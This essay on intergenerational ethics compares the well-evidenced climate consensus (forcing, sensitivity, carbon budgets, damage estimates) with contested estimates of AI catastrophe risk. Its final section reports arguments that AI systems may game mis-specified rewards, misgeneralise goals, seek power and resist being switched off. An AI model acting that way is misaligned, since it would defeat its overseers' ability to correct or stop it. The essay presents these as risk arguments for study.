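# Contested Evidence on AI Risk, the Climate Science Consensus and Duties to Future Generations

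## What the theoretical storm is and where evidence enters it

Intergenerational ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about what people alive today owe to people who do not yet exist. For about thirty years its main practical case has been climate change, because today's greenhouse gas emissions will alter living conditions for centuries. Philosophers working on it have been able to take most of the physical facts from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988 to assess published research on climate change for governments. The IPCC does no research of its own. Scientists from many countries write its reports, and member governments approve the summaries.

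Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer case. Some researchers think advanced AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Nobody has a physical model of such an event comparable to a climate model, and informed people's estimates of its probability differ by factors of ten to more than a hundred. So it is unclear what duties to future generations can be based on when experts dispute the size of the danger. Climate ethicists faced a milder version of this difficulty early on, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner included it in a wider account of why people fail to act.

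### Gardiner's three storms

*A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner, 2006) takes its title from Sebastian Junger's book about the Andrea Gail, a fishing boat that ran into three storms at once. Gardiner uses the phrase to mean a convergence of separate problems, each of which makes it harder to behave ethically. He identifies three in climate change, which he calls the global, intergenerational and theoretical storms.

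The global storm comes from how the problem spreads over space. Emissions from any country affect the climate everywhere, no single agent controls them, and no world institution can compel countries to cut them. Many analysts treat this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer general cooperation to general defection. A familiar remedy is for the parties to agree on sanctions that penalize defection. Gardiner thinks scientific uncertainty makes such an agreement harder to reach. A government without trustworthy figures for the damage warming will do to its own country may wonder whether it would be better off with climate change, and then it has less reason to want an agreement.

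The intergenerational storm arises because causes and effects also spread over time, and Gardiner regards it as the more serious problem. People who burn fossil fuels get the energy now, while much of the damage comes later. In *We Never Had Paris* (2026), he calls the resulting temptation the tyranny of the contemporary and illustrates it with a series of generations that never overlap. Each cares only about its own period and takes a modest benefit that imposes severe burdens on all its successors, so the fourth generation bears burdens from the first three. Sanctions cannot help, because later generations can neither punish earlier ones nor offer them anything in return.

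The theoretical storm is what Gardiner calls our "current theoretical ineptitude". He writes that even the best moral theories have severe difficulty with basic matters in long-term problems, including scientific uncertainty, intergenerational equity, contingent persons, nonhuman animals and nature. His 2006 article gives the storm one short paragraph and declines to go into detail. His 2011 book of the same main title gives it two chapters. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a longer list from the book, which keeps scientific uncertainty and adds international justice.

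Intergenerational equity concerns how much weight to give later people's interests relative to our own. Economists usually answer with a discount rate, the percentage by which a future cost shrinks for each year of delay, and the choice of rate can affect the result more than anything else. A harm worth $1 million in a hundred years counts as about $370,000 today at 1 per cent a year, and as about $7,600 at 5 per cent. Contingent persons are people whose existence depends on what we choose. A large change in energy policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so over a century or so it produces a different population. If those people have lives worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made any of them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

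Scientific uncertainty causes a different kind of problem, most visibly for theories that tell us to bring about the best outcome. Utilitarians judge acts by their total consequences, so they need some form of cost-benefit analysis. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gardiner argues that the uncertainties about climate change are too great for anyone to estimate those costs and benefits reliably, even though we can know that disaster lies ahead. He calls this "cost-benefit paralysis".

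His list therefore mixes two kinds of ignorance that are useful to separate, about what we owe and about what our acts will cause. We could not derive the right discount rate from a perfect climate model, or the extent of sea level rise from a complete theory of justice. Gardiner opens the 2006 article with a similar distinction from the IPCC, which says that the sciences can provide evidence about what counts as dangerous interference with the climate, but that decisions on the matter are value judgements. The item he calls scientific uncertainty involves both kinds of ignorance. Reducing the uncertainty is a job for scientists, but the lack of good guidance on how to act while it lasts is part of the theoretical storm.

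Disputed evidence about AI thus deepens an existing part of the storm. This extends Gardiner's account to a case he did not have in mind. He mentions nuclear proliferation, nuclear waste and intensive agriculture as other problems in which the tyranny of the contemporary appears. AI fits the intergenerational storm less neatly than those do, because a catastrophe might well fall on the generation that caused it. It fits the theoretical storm directly, because acting under scientific uncertainty has been on Gardiner's list since 2006, and AI involves much more of that uncertainty.

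Marcello Di Paola complained that Gardiner announces a theoretical storm and then relies on clear duties of justice. Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, replied that we lack robust theory but can still make some moral judgements without it. We can identify obvious cases of failure, draw constraints from them, and look for points on which rival theories overlap. His central example is a generation that takes modest benefits and leaves very heavy burdens to everyone after it. A utilitarian would condemn this, as would someone concerned with fairness or callousness, so we don't need to choose between their views first.

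The reply is a good one for climate change, but it is more limited for AI because the high costs are given in the example. Judgements about clear cases provide much less guidance when people dispute whether the costs will ever arrive.

### Moral corruption and unreasonable doubt

The three storms make bad behaviour tempting, and people under temptation look for excuses. Gardiner uses "moral corruption" to mean the self-serving reasoning by which a generation excuses itself from its duties, and he lists eight devices: distraction, complacency, unreasonable doubt, selective attention, delusion, pandering, false witness and hypocrisy. The 2011 book illustrates this with Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, in which John Dashwood promises his dying father to help his half-sisters. His wife Fanny never denies outright that he has obligations to family, but she argues that half-blood is a weak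 tie and that his own son has the stronger claim, and the promised help dwindles to almost nothing. Gardiner says he is less concerned with blaming people like the Dashwoods than with protecting public debate, because distorted talk can stop a whole society from seeing its problem properly.

Unreasonable doubt is the device that bears most directly on evidence. Gardiner calls promoting it the most obvious example of corruption, and means doubt about basic science so strong that no evidence can shift it. Biddle, Kidd and Leuschner (2017) write in *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* that criticism is essential to science, but that people have also used it to manufacture doubt and so delay public policy on tobacco and greenhouse gas emissions.

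The word "unreasonable" matters because Gardiner cannot mean that all doubt is corrupt. In the article that lists this device, he treats uncertainty about the national effects of warming as real. Doubt becomes an excuse when the evidence would have convinced an honest inquirer. People can apply that test to the basic physics of warming, but it is much harder to apply to AI, where informed and sincere people still disagree. A developer who calls the danger of AI unproven may be making an excuse or reporting the evidence fairly, and the statement alone doesn't show which.

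Other philosophers doubt that corruption explains as much as Gardiner thinks. Hourdequin (2026), in *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"*, attributes some of the delay to moral ambivalence, as in parents who worry about the climate but also want their children to travel to sports competitions. Fritsch (2026), in *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, would add "economic corruption", meaning the hold that investors and firms have over governments. Schmidtz and Shahar (2026), in *We never had Paris*, object to the metaphor because a perfect storm is a freak event and failure in global diplomacy is normal. Their objection does little to weaken the individual parts of Gardiner's account, since he describes the tyranny of the contemporary as a standing threat in human affairs. The other two responses widen the range of motives for delay, and doubt is convenient for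 people with nearly any of these motives.

### Three jobs for evidence

Evidence can show that a duty exists, show how much it demands, and make it enforceable.

A landlord lets a flat with an old gas boiler, and the tenant tells him she has headaches that go away whenever she leaves the building. Headaches have many causes, but one is carbon monoxide, which can kill, so the landlord now has a duty to do something. He can't tell from her complaint how much he must do. He needs an engineer to take a meter reading before he knows whether to clean the flue or to buy a new boiler and put the tenant in a hotel in the meantime. If he refuses to act, she will need evidence that a court or the local council accepts, such as a signed report from a registered engineer. A cheap meter of her own might give the same number, but the reading might not be accepted.

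How strong the evidence must be depends on what it is used for. A weak sign can be enough to show that there is a duty, at least when the possible harm is grave and the first step demands little. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Gardiner's maxim from the 2011 book, "Scientific uncertainty does not justify inaction", and he also defends precaution as a respectable principle. Working out how much a duty demands takes measurement, or at least an estimate that narrows the options. Enforcement takes evidence that other people will accept, even reluctantly, and unreasonable doubt does the most harm here. A decent landlord will act on the headaches, but a bad one can keep asking for more readings, and only an outside standard of proof will stop him.

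In discussing climate treaties, Gardiner separates the existence of a duty from its enforcement. In the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the world's governments committed themselves to protecting present and future generations. Gardiner thinks this promise made only a small moral difference, since most of the reason to act would have been just as strong without it. But a public promise gives citizens and other governments something to hold a state to.

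A dispute over numbers need not undermine all three jobs equally. One person may put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, and both may conclude that developers owe something to future generations. They will probably disagree about how much, and a developer who dislikes the answer can use their disagreement as an excuse.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and consensus

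Risk, in the strict sense, means that we know the possible outcomes and can put agreed probabilities on them, as an insurer can with house fires. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities of outcomes. Everyday phrases such as "climate risk" and "AI risk" cover both.

Scientific consensus means agreement among the relevant experts that owes more to shared evidence than to shared interest or pressure. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that outsiders who cannot check a claim themselves may infer that it is true from experts' agreement when knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. This requires ruling out some other explanations.

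Experts can agree on something without knowing it. They may be right by luck, like a person who reads the right time off a broken watch. They may also share an error that they are in no position to correct. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, but the real cause was a bacterium. Miller finds several unconnected reasons why the mistake lasted. An eminent researcher had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies had little interest in replacing a lifetime of antacids with one course of antibiotics. Agreement can also be tactical. In a 1956 report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences, leading geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe doses because they feared that physicists would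 otherwise take over the subject and thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

To exclude such explanations, Miller sets three conditions:

- **Social calibration.** The experts share standards of evidence, formal methods and a basic picture of what they are studying, so that they really do agree about the same thing.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** The agreement rests on varied lines of evidence, and all of them seem to point the same way.
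- **Social diversity.** The experts differ in background, institution and financial ties.

He defends the last condition by imagining that many kinds of study find passive smoking harmless, and that tobacco companies then turn out to have paid for all of them. The evidence is as varied as before, but the agreement is no longer a good reason to believe the conclusion.

Experts can meet these conditions to different degrees, and meeting them makes knowledge likely but does not guarantee it. Miller does not require unanimity. If each of a hundred people has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all hundred accept it is below 1 per cent, while the chance that more than ninety do is about 97 per cent. A few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, but he sees no reason to say there is no consensus.

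Opinion surveys do badly by this standard. Miller uses Steve Fuller's notion of an accidental consensus, in which each person reaches the same view separately and for private reasons. The usual example is a random group of survey respondents, who may understand the question differently and whose answers can change if a pollster rewords it. So if AI researchers began to give similar answers in surveys, that alone would not show that they had the kind of consensus climate scientists have. Disagreement about AI does not prove that nobody has good evidence either, because people who know something may still fail to agree through rivalry, misunderstanding or poor communication. But without agreement, outsiders lack the easiest way to tell who has good evidence.

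That is a serious loss for enforcement in a democracy. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can find out whether trustworthy scientists agree about global warming, and so can judge climate policy without judging the science. Many Americans had not done so, and she discusses the gap that surveys found between public opinion and the scientific consensus. Consensus gives voters a way to hold a government to its duty, though they may not use it. A citizen who applies Anderson's advice to AI will find credible experts on several sides and will have to examine their arguments.

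## What climate models and observations establish, and what damage estimates do not

Climate scientists agree most firmly on a short chain of causes. Carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels builds up in the air and traps heat that would otherwise escape to space, which warms the planet. Scientists can quantify each step, and anyone with a calculator can follow most of the arithmetic. Economists' estimates of what the warming will cost differ at least as widely as estimates of the danger from AI.

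### From carbon dioxide to trapped heat

Before industrialisation the air held about 278 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. By 2025 it held 425.6 ppm, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update that applies the IPCC's methods to new data between its main reports. Oceans and plants take up roughly half of what people emit, and much of the rest stays in the air for centuries.

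Sunlight passes through carbon dioxide almost unhindered. The ground and the sea give the energy back as infrared radiation, which the gas absorbs, so with more of the gas in the air less heat escapes to space. Climate scientists call the resulting imbalance radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide a simple formula comes close:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

Here C is the new concentration, C₀ the old one, and ln the natural logarithm. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues obtained the formula by running a standard radiation model at many concentrations and fitting a curve to the results, rather than by deriving it from first principles, as Science of Doom's *CO2 an insignificant trace gas part seven the boring numbers* (2010) explains. The IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001 reported that such formulas agree with full calculations to within 5 per cent. Etminan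 (2016) later revised the formula, and the resulting forcing since 1750 was within 1 per cent of the IPCC's value. The difference reached about 10 per cent only at 2,000 ppm, nearly five times today's level.

Because the relationship is logarithmic, every doubling of carbon dioxide adds the same amount. The gas already absorbs nearly all the radiation at the wavelengths it blocks best, so further gas absorbs mainly at the edges of that band, where each addition has less effect than the one before. Going from 278 to 556 ppm adds 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7 watts. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, gives 3.93 watts, plus or minus 0.47. This figure is higher partly because it includes quick changes in clouds, water vapour and air temperature before the surface has warmed.

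Revisions to this number have been small. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979) used about 4 watts, with an estimated uncertainty of 25%. The IPCC's first figure, in 1990, was 4.37, and by 2001 newer studies had lowered it to between 3.5 and 4.1. For the carbon dioxide level in 2025, the simple formula gives 2.3 watts, and the detailed estimate in the 2026 update is 2.37.

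### Climate sensitivity

A warmer object radiates more heat, so the Earth warms only until the extra heat it gives off cancels the forcing. If nothing else changed, each degree of warming would send about 3.3 more watts per square metre out to space, and a doubling of carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by roughly 1.2°C.

Other things do change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Snow and ice melt and expose darker ground, and cloud cover shifts. These feedbacks hold back much of the extra outgoing heat, and the net loss comes to about 1.3 watts for each degree. Dividing the forcing by this number gives the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which scientists call climate sensitivity:

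3.9 ÷ 1.3 = 3.0°C

Climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is the radiative forcing from that doubling divided by the net feedback, and the feedback is the uncertain part. The IPCC chapter adds up the feedbacks one process at a time and gets 1.16 watts per square metre per degree, which would mean a sensitivity of 3.4°C. Its best overall estimate, which takes other evidence into account, is 3°C, and that implies a feedback of 1.3. The process-based range runs from 0.51 to 1.81, evenly spaced around 1.16, but division makes the temperature range lopsided, with 7.7°C at 0.51 and 2.2°C at 1.81. An error of the same size in the feedback can therefore lower the estimate by about one degree or raise it by more than four. Much of the argument about climate catastrophe comes from this lopsidedness.

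Jule Charney's group produced the first famous range for the warming caused by doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. Nine scientists met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, for five days in July 1979 to review the available computer models. The more realistic ones gave 2 to 3.5°C. Allowing for errors the models might share, the group estimated 3°C with a probable error of 1.5°C, or 1.5 to 4.5°C. They also looked for any overlooked physical effect that could make the warming negligible, and found none. They thought the oceans might delay visible warming by decades, so Verner Suomi warned in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

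The estimated range for climate sensitivity hardly moved for a long time, and in 2007 the IPCC still gave 2 to 4.5°C. More powerful computers did not narrow it, and *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* notes that estimates from the newest generation of models vary more widely than those from the one before. Progress came from combining different kinds of evidence. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), Steven Sherwood and colleagues used the physics of individual feedbacks, the historical temperature record and ancient climates. They found a sensitivity below 2°C hard to reconcile with any of the three. The IPCC took a similar approach in 2021 and kept 3°C as its best estimate, with a likely range (at least two chances in three) of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

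Thermometer records and measurements of ocean heat provide the strongest evidence against low climate sensitivity. They make a value below 1.6°C extremely unlikely, but they do little to limit the top of the range. Without adjustment, the record since the nineteenth century gives a central estimate of 2.5°C and an upper limit of 4.8°C. However, the oceans have warmed in an uneven pattern that may have helped the planet shed heat, and this effect may not last. When Forster and colleagues allowed for a large change in the pattern, the central estimate rose to 3.5°C and the upper limit to 13.8°C.

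Evidence from the last ice age is more useful for limiting the upper end of the range for climate sensitivity. About 20,000 years ago the world was 5 to 7°C colder than before industrialisation, and scientists know fairly well how much of the cooling force came from low carbon dioxide and how much from ice sheets reflecting sunlight. If sensitivity were well above 4.5°C, the ice age should have been colder than it was. Satellite observations and finer simulations have also cut the uncertainty about clouds by around half since the previous IPCC report. Clouds remain the largest source of doubt, but it now looks very unlikely that changes in them will reduce warming overall.

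This is close to the varied evidence Miller wants behind an agreement. A mistake in interpreting the chemistry of old sediments would not also distort readings from a satellite or a ship's thermometer. Researchers use models to interpret most of the lines of evidence, so the lines are not wholly separate, but their weaknesses differ.

The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* compares the 1979 estimate with observations from the following four decades, when carbon dioxide rose by about 21 per cent and the surface warmed by about 0.66°C. That is the warming one would expect if doubling carbon dioxide raised temperatures by about 2.5°C. The comparison is approximate, because the oceans had not finished warming and other greenhouse gases and sunlight-reflecting particles also affected the result. Still, Charney's group made its forecast before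 most of the warming had happened.

### Total emissions and the carbon budget

Temperature rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. A tonne released today adds less forcing than a tonne released in 1900 because the air already holds more of the gas. But seawater absorbs a smaller share as it takes up more carbon, so more of today's tonne stays in the air, and the two effects roughly cancel. After emissions stop, the oceans keep removing carbon dioxide from the air. The resulting cooling roughly offsets the further surface warming that occurs as the deep water warms, so temperatures stay more or less level, though how level is still uncertain.

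Each additional 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If warming depends on total emissions, any temperature limit also limits how much more people can emit, which scientists call the remaining carbon budget. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016–2025, and Forster and colleagues expect another 0.10°C from gases and particles other than carbon dioxide, which leaves 0.16°C before warming reaches 1.5°C. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that allows about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of that decade. Emissions since then have used up 213 billion, and thawing permafrost and similar effects take another 7 billion. After rounding, the published budget from the start of 2026 is 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. At the current rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, the world would use this up in a little more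 than three years.

Remaining carbon dioxide from the start of 2026, in billions of tonnes, by chance of staying below each limit:

| Warming limit | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 130 | 80 | 30 |
| 1.7°C | 500 | 390 | 300 |
| 2.0°C | 1,050 | 860 | 690 |

The figures are less exact than they look, because their probabilities cover only the uncertainty in how temperature responds to carbon dioxide. Faster or slower cuts in methane and other pollutants could raise or lower any of the figures by around 200 billion tonnes, which is more than the central budget for 1.5°C.

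A carbon budget also depends on two choices that measurements cannot settle: the temperature limit and the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Accepting an even chance of staying within the limit leaves more than four times as much to emit as requiring a five-in-six chance. Once governments have made those choices, scientists can calculate the budget in tonnes. Courts have used such budgets to judge national targets. Nobody can calculate an equivalent budget for AI, because there is no agreed quantity whose total determines the chance of catastrophe.

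### Attributing the warming

Carbon dioxide and temperature could in principle have risen together by coincidence. Attribution means working out how much each possible cause contributed to the observed warming. Each cause leaves its own pattern over time and often over space. For instance, a brighter sun would warm both the upper and lower atmosphere, while extra carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere and cools the upper. Researchers estimate the pattern each cause would produce and look for the combination that best fits the temperature record.

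The 2026 update combines three statistical methods. One uses observed temperatures and the history of forcing, and the other two compare observations with climate model simulations. Their combined estimate of human-caused warming for 2016–2025 is 1.24°C, with a likely range of 1.0 to 1.5°C, compared with observed warming of 1.26°C. Greenhouse gases alone contributed about 1.52°C, and other human influences, chiefly sunlight-reflecting particles from burning fuel, offset about 0.28°C of that. The sun and volcanoes contributed about 0.04°C.

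Total human-caused warming is more certain than how much each influence contributed. Human influences other than greenhouse gases might have cooled the planet by as much as 0.8°C or warmed it slightly, and greenhouse gases must have warmed it correspondingly more or less. But no plausible combination leaves the human contribution near zero. Averaged over the solar cycle, changes in the sun's output have added about 0.01 watts of forcing per square metre since 1750, while human activities have added about 3.1.

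Ocean heat provides a check that does not rely on air temperatures. The 2021 chapter uses forcing and the planet's response to it to calculate that the Earth should have gained about 340 zettajoules of energy between 1971 and 2018 (a zettajoule is a billion trillion joules). Measurements, most of them in the ocean, gave 284, with a range of 96 to 471. The calculated and measured ranges are wide but overlap comfortably, and the entire measured range indicates that the planet gained heat.

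This evidence is strong enough to show that emitters have some duty. They are changing the conditions in which later people will live, and they can know it. How much they should give up to avoid the harm depends on how bad it will be, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

### The social cost of carbon

Economists try to put a money value on all the future damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They call this value the social cost of carbon. To calculate it, they estimate how much the tonne will warm the world, convert that warming into yearly losses, and convert the future losses into today's money.

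Under the first Trump administration, US agencies valued the damage from emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $1 to $7. The US Environmental Protection Agency set the figure at $190 in 2023, and a 2024 working paper by Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig on the macroeconomic effects of climate change estimated more than $1,000. The highest estimate is about a thousand times the lowest, a wider gap than in most disputes about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

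Part of the gap exists because the lowest figures counted only damage inside the United States, although a tonne emitted there warms every country. Bilal and Känzig estimated losses from swings in global temperature, whereas earlier economists had mostly used each country's own weather. Much of the rest comes from discounting. The Environmental Protection Agency's figure was $120 with a discount rate of 2.5 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent.

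Many economists build the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = δ + η × g

The first term, δ, is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future. The second multiplies g, the growth rate of consumption, by η, which expresses how much less an extra dollar matters to someone already rich. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set δ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and growth at 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. If δ is 1.5 per cent, η is 2 and growth is 1.75 per cent, the rate is 5 per cent. William Nordhaus, the best-known economist arguing for a higher rate than Stern's, favoured values close to these at the time.

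At a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, a flood that will destroy $1 million of property in a hundred years counts as a loss of $1,000,000 ÷ 1.014¹⁰⁰, or about $249,000 today. At 5 per cent, it counts as about $7,600, so the first figure is about 33 times the second. Economists who use the two rates would differ by that factor over how much to spend on preventing the flood, even if they agreed on every fact about it.

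Growth is a forecasting question, but the choice of δ depends on the ethical question of whether a child born in 2100 matters less because she is born later. The choice of η is also partly ethical. Gardiner lists scientific uncertainty and intergenerational equity separately, but the social cost of carbon combines them into one number, and readers can't tell from that number alone how much each contributed.

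Estimates of climate damage, like estimates of AI risk, vary widely. But anyone can change the discount rate in a climate-economic model and see how the carbon price changes, and can trace much of the disagreement to a few stated inputs. People who disagree about AI catastrophe have no common model in which to do this. Economists who disagree over whether the price should be $7 or $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide also at least agree that emitting it causes warming.

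### A retracted damage estimate

Economists disagree about how much damage a given amount of warming will do, as well as about discounting. A recent case shows how fragile such damage estimates can be. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They used 40 years of temperature, rainfall and income data from about 1,600 regions to estimate how weather affects economic growth. From this they projected that by 2049 the world would lose 19 per cent of its income to climate change, or $38 trillion a year.

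The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, based an update of its climate scenarios on the study, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. Other researchers then reanalysed the data, and *Nature* published two critiques in August 2025. One showed that the results depended heavily on one country, Uzbekistan, whose economic figures for the late 1990s were faulty. The other argued that the study understated its uncertainty, because neighbouring regions tend to share weather and economic shocks and so do not provide independent evidence.

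The authors told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed. Correcting the data and the method widened their likely range for the mid-century loss from 11–29 per cent to 6–31 per cent. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction. The authors withdrew the paper on 3 December 2025, and the Potsdam Institute announced in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) that they would submit a new version for review.

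The revised range still includes the original 19 per cent, and even its lower end is a serious loss. None of the work on forcing, sensitivity or attribution relied on the study. But a few years of bad data from Uzbekistan could shift its estimate of worldwide damage, so that estimate has little of the varied evidence that supports estimates of climate sensitivity. Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reports that the corrected analysis showed a smaller economic impact, and people who want to delay climate policy can use that finding.

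Other economists think damage estimates are usually too low. In *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change*, Stern argues that many models come close to assuming modest damage because they build in steady growth, almost rule out catastrophe from the start, and leave out the large-scale migration and conflict that he thinks matter most. If he is right, even a careful average of published estimates would be too low, because the studies share these omissions.

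### Weitzman and the extreme outcomes

The economist Martin Weitzman went further and argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the worst outcomes could dominate the calculation. He began with 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the IPCC had cited in 2007. Averaging them roughly, he put the chance of a sensitivity above 7°C at about 5 per cent, and above 10°C at about 1 per cent. He then added the carbon that warming might release from permafrost and wetlands.

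Released carbon adds more warming when climate sensitivity is already high. Weitzman wrote sensitivity as 1.2 ÷ (1 − g), where g is the share of the warming that feedbacks supply, and used other researchers' estimate that released carbon would raise g by 0.067. That increase would raise a sensitivity of 3°C, where g is 0.6, to only 3.6°C, but it would raise a sensitivity of 7°C to 11.5°C. For his base case, he rounded to a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and said his argument did not depend on the exact values.

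The argument concerns the tail of a probability distribution, which covers extreme outcomes. As outcomes become more extreme, their probability falls very fast in a thin tail, such as that of the bell curve, and more slowly in a fat tail. Weitzman pointed out that a bell curve has a thin tail only if we already know its width. If we must estimate the width from limited observations, and start with no firm view of it, statistical theory gives us a different curve, Student's t, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. More data makes the tails thinner but never thin, because past experience contains little information about events far outside it.

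Weitzman combined this with a common assumption about welfare, that an extra dollar is worth more the poorer you are, and that its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. As the imagined disaster gets worse, its probability shrinks like a power of its size, while the value of an extra dollar to the survivors grows exponentially. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so multiplying the two and adding up over all possible disasters gives an infinite total. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that we should sacrifice almost everything now to give people a little more after a catastrophe.

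Weitzman did not take the infinite answer literally. He proposed a floor below which consumption cannot fall, and tied it to what a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, a typical figure for a single human life, the floor is about 1 per cent of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, which he thought might suit a whole civilisation better, the floor is about 0.1 per cent. The answer is then finite, but it depends heavily on the value assigned to a civilisation's survival, which nobody knows.

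Nordhaus (2010) objected that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the shape of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. The infinity disappears, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again, if the tail is slightly thinner or if the welfare function does not fall without limit as consumption nears zero. Another worry is that the argument proves too much, since Weitzman himself mentions other possible catastrophes, including pandemics, asteroids and runaway computer systems, and we can't give unlimited priority to each.

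Weitzman answered the first objection in his original article, arguing that cutting off the tail or changing the welfare function removes the infinity but leaves a very large number that depends on the cutoff. He added in 2011 that he was far more committed to the basic idea than to its mathematical form. Nordhaus has the better case on the mathematics, since a theorem that fails under small changes to its assumptions is a poor basis for unlimited spending. But the sensitivity Weitzman describes is real, and it affects Nordhaus's calculations as well, because leaving out the tail is also an assumption about it.

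Extreme warming now looks less likely than it did in 2009. Weitzman then put the chance of more than 7°C at 5 per cent, whereas the IPCC's very likely range now ends at 5°C, which leaves roughly a 5 per cent chance of anything higher. Much of this change came from evidence about the ice age. Yet the IPCC has only medium confidence in its upper limit and cannot exclude higher values. Climate scientists narrowed the range of possible warming through research, but economists have no comparable way to learn what it would be like to live in a world 6°C hotter.

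### Ice sheets and ocean currents

Some of the open questions are in physical science. The standard definition of climate sensitivity leaves out ice sheets, which respond over centuries and millennia, and their collapse is hard to model. The IPCC's 2021 report gives a likely sea level rise of up to about 1 metre by 2100 in its highest-emission scenario, but says that a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. A coastal city would plan very differently for a 2-metre rise than for a 1-metre rise.

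Researchers also disagree about how close the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northward, is to collapse. The IPCC considers it very likely that the circulation will weaken this century, and has medium confidence that it will not collapse abruptly before 2100. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated in 2023 that a collapse could come between 2025 and 2095. Other researchers replied that the temperature record they used can't support such a definite estimate. Informed people disagree in much the same way about whether an AI disaster is near, though ocean researchers agree on the basic physics and can monitor the currents for signs of change.

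The consensus covers the causes of warming and its approximate size, but it is weaker on extremes and on the monetary value of damage. Governments have partly avoided these disagreements by setting temperature limits, which let them count tonnes of carbon dioxide without first agreeing on the cost of each tonne. Choosing a limit still requires a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. But a government that accepts a 2°C limit can use physics to estimate how much more carbon dioxide can be emitted, whether it believes each tonne causes $7 or $1,000 of damage.

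## Arguments and risk models for AI catastrophe

Unlike climate scientists, who can start from the measured behaviour of greenhouse gases, people who estimate the danger from advanced AI start from an argument about how a system with its own goals would behave. They then assign probabilities to the events that would have to follow for a catastrophe to occur. The argument has definite premises, so people who disagree about the danger can at least say which premise they doubt.

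### The argument from power-seeking

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it automatically until its behaviour scores well on some measure. They can observe its behaviour, but they do not directly control or fully understand its aims. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) bases a leading version of the argument for AI catastrophe on this limited control and understanding in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

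The measure used to reward an AI system may be a poor stand-in for what its developers want, a problem known as reward mis-specification. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an experiment in which researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top. It learned to turn the red brick upright and let go. A system can also learn a goal that works in training and fails elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

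These mistakes are harmless in a toy but become alarming if the instrumental convergence thesis is true. According to this thesis, systems with very different goals might all try to get money, computing power and freedom from being switched off, because these make almost any goal easier to reach. Carlsmith applies it only to systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what power would do for them. He compares the danger with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up, except that a system of this kind would also work against the people trying to stop it.

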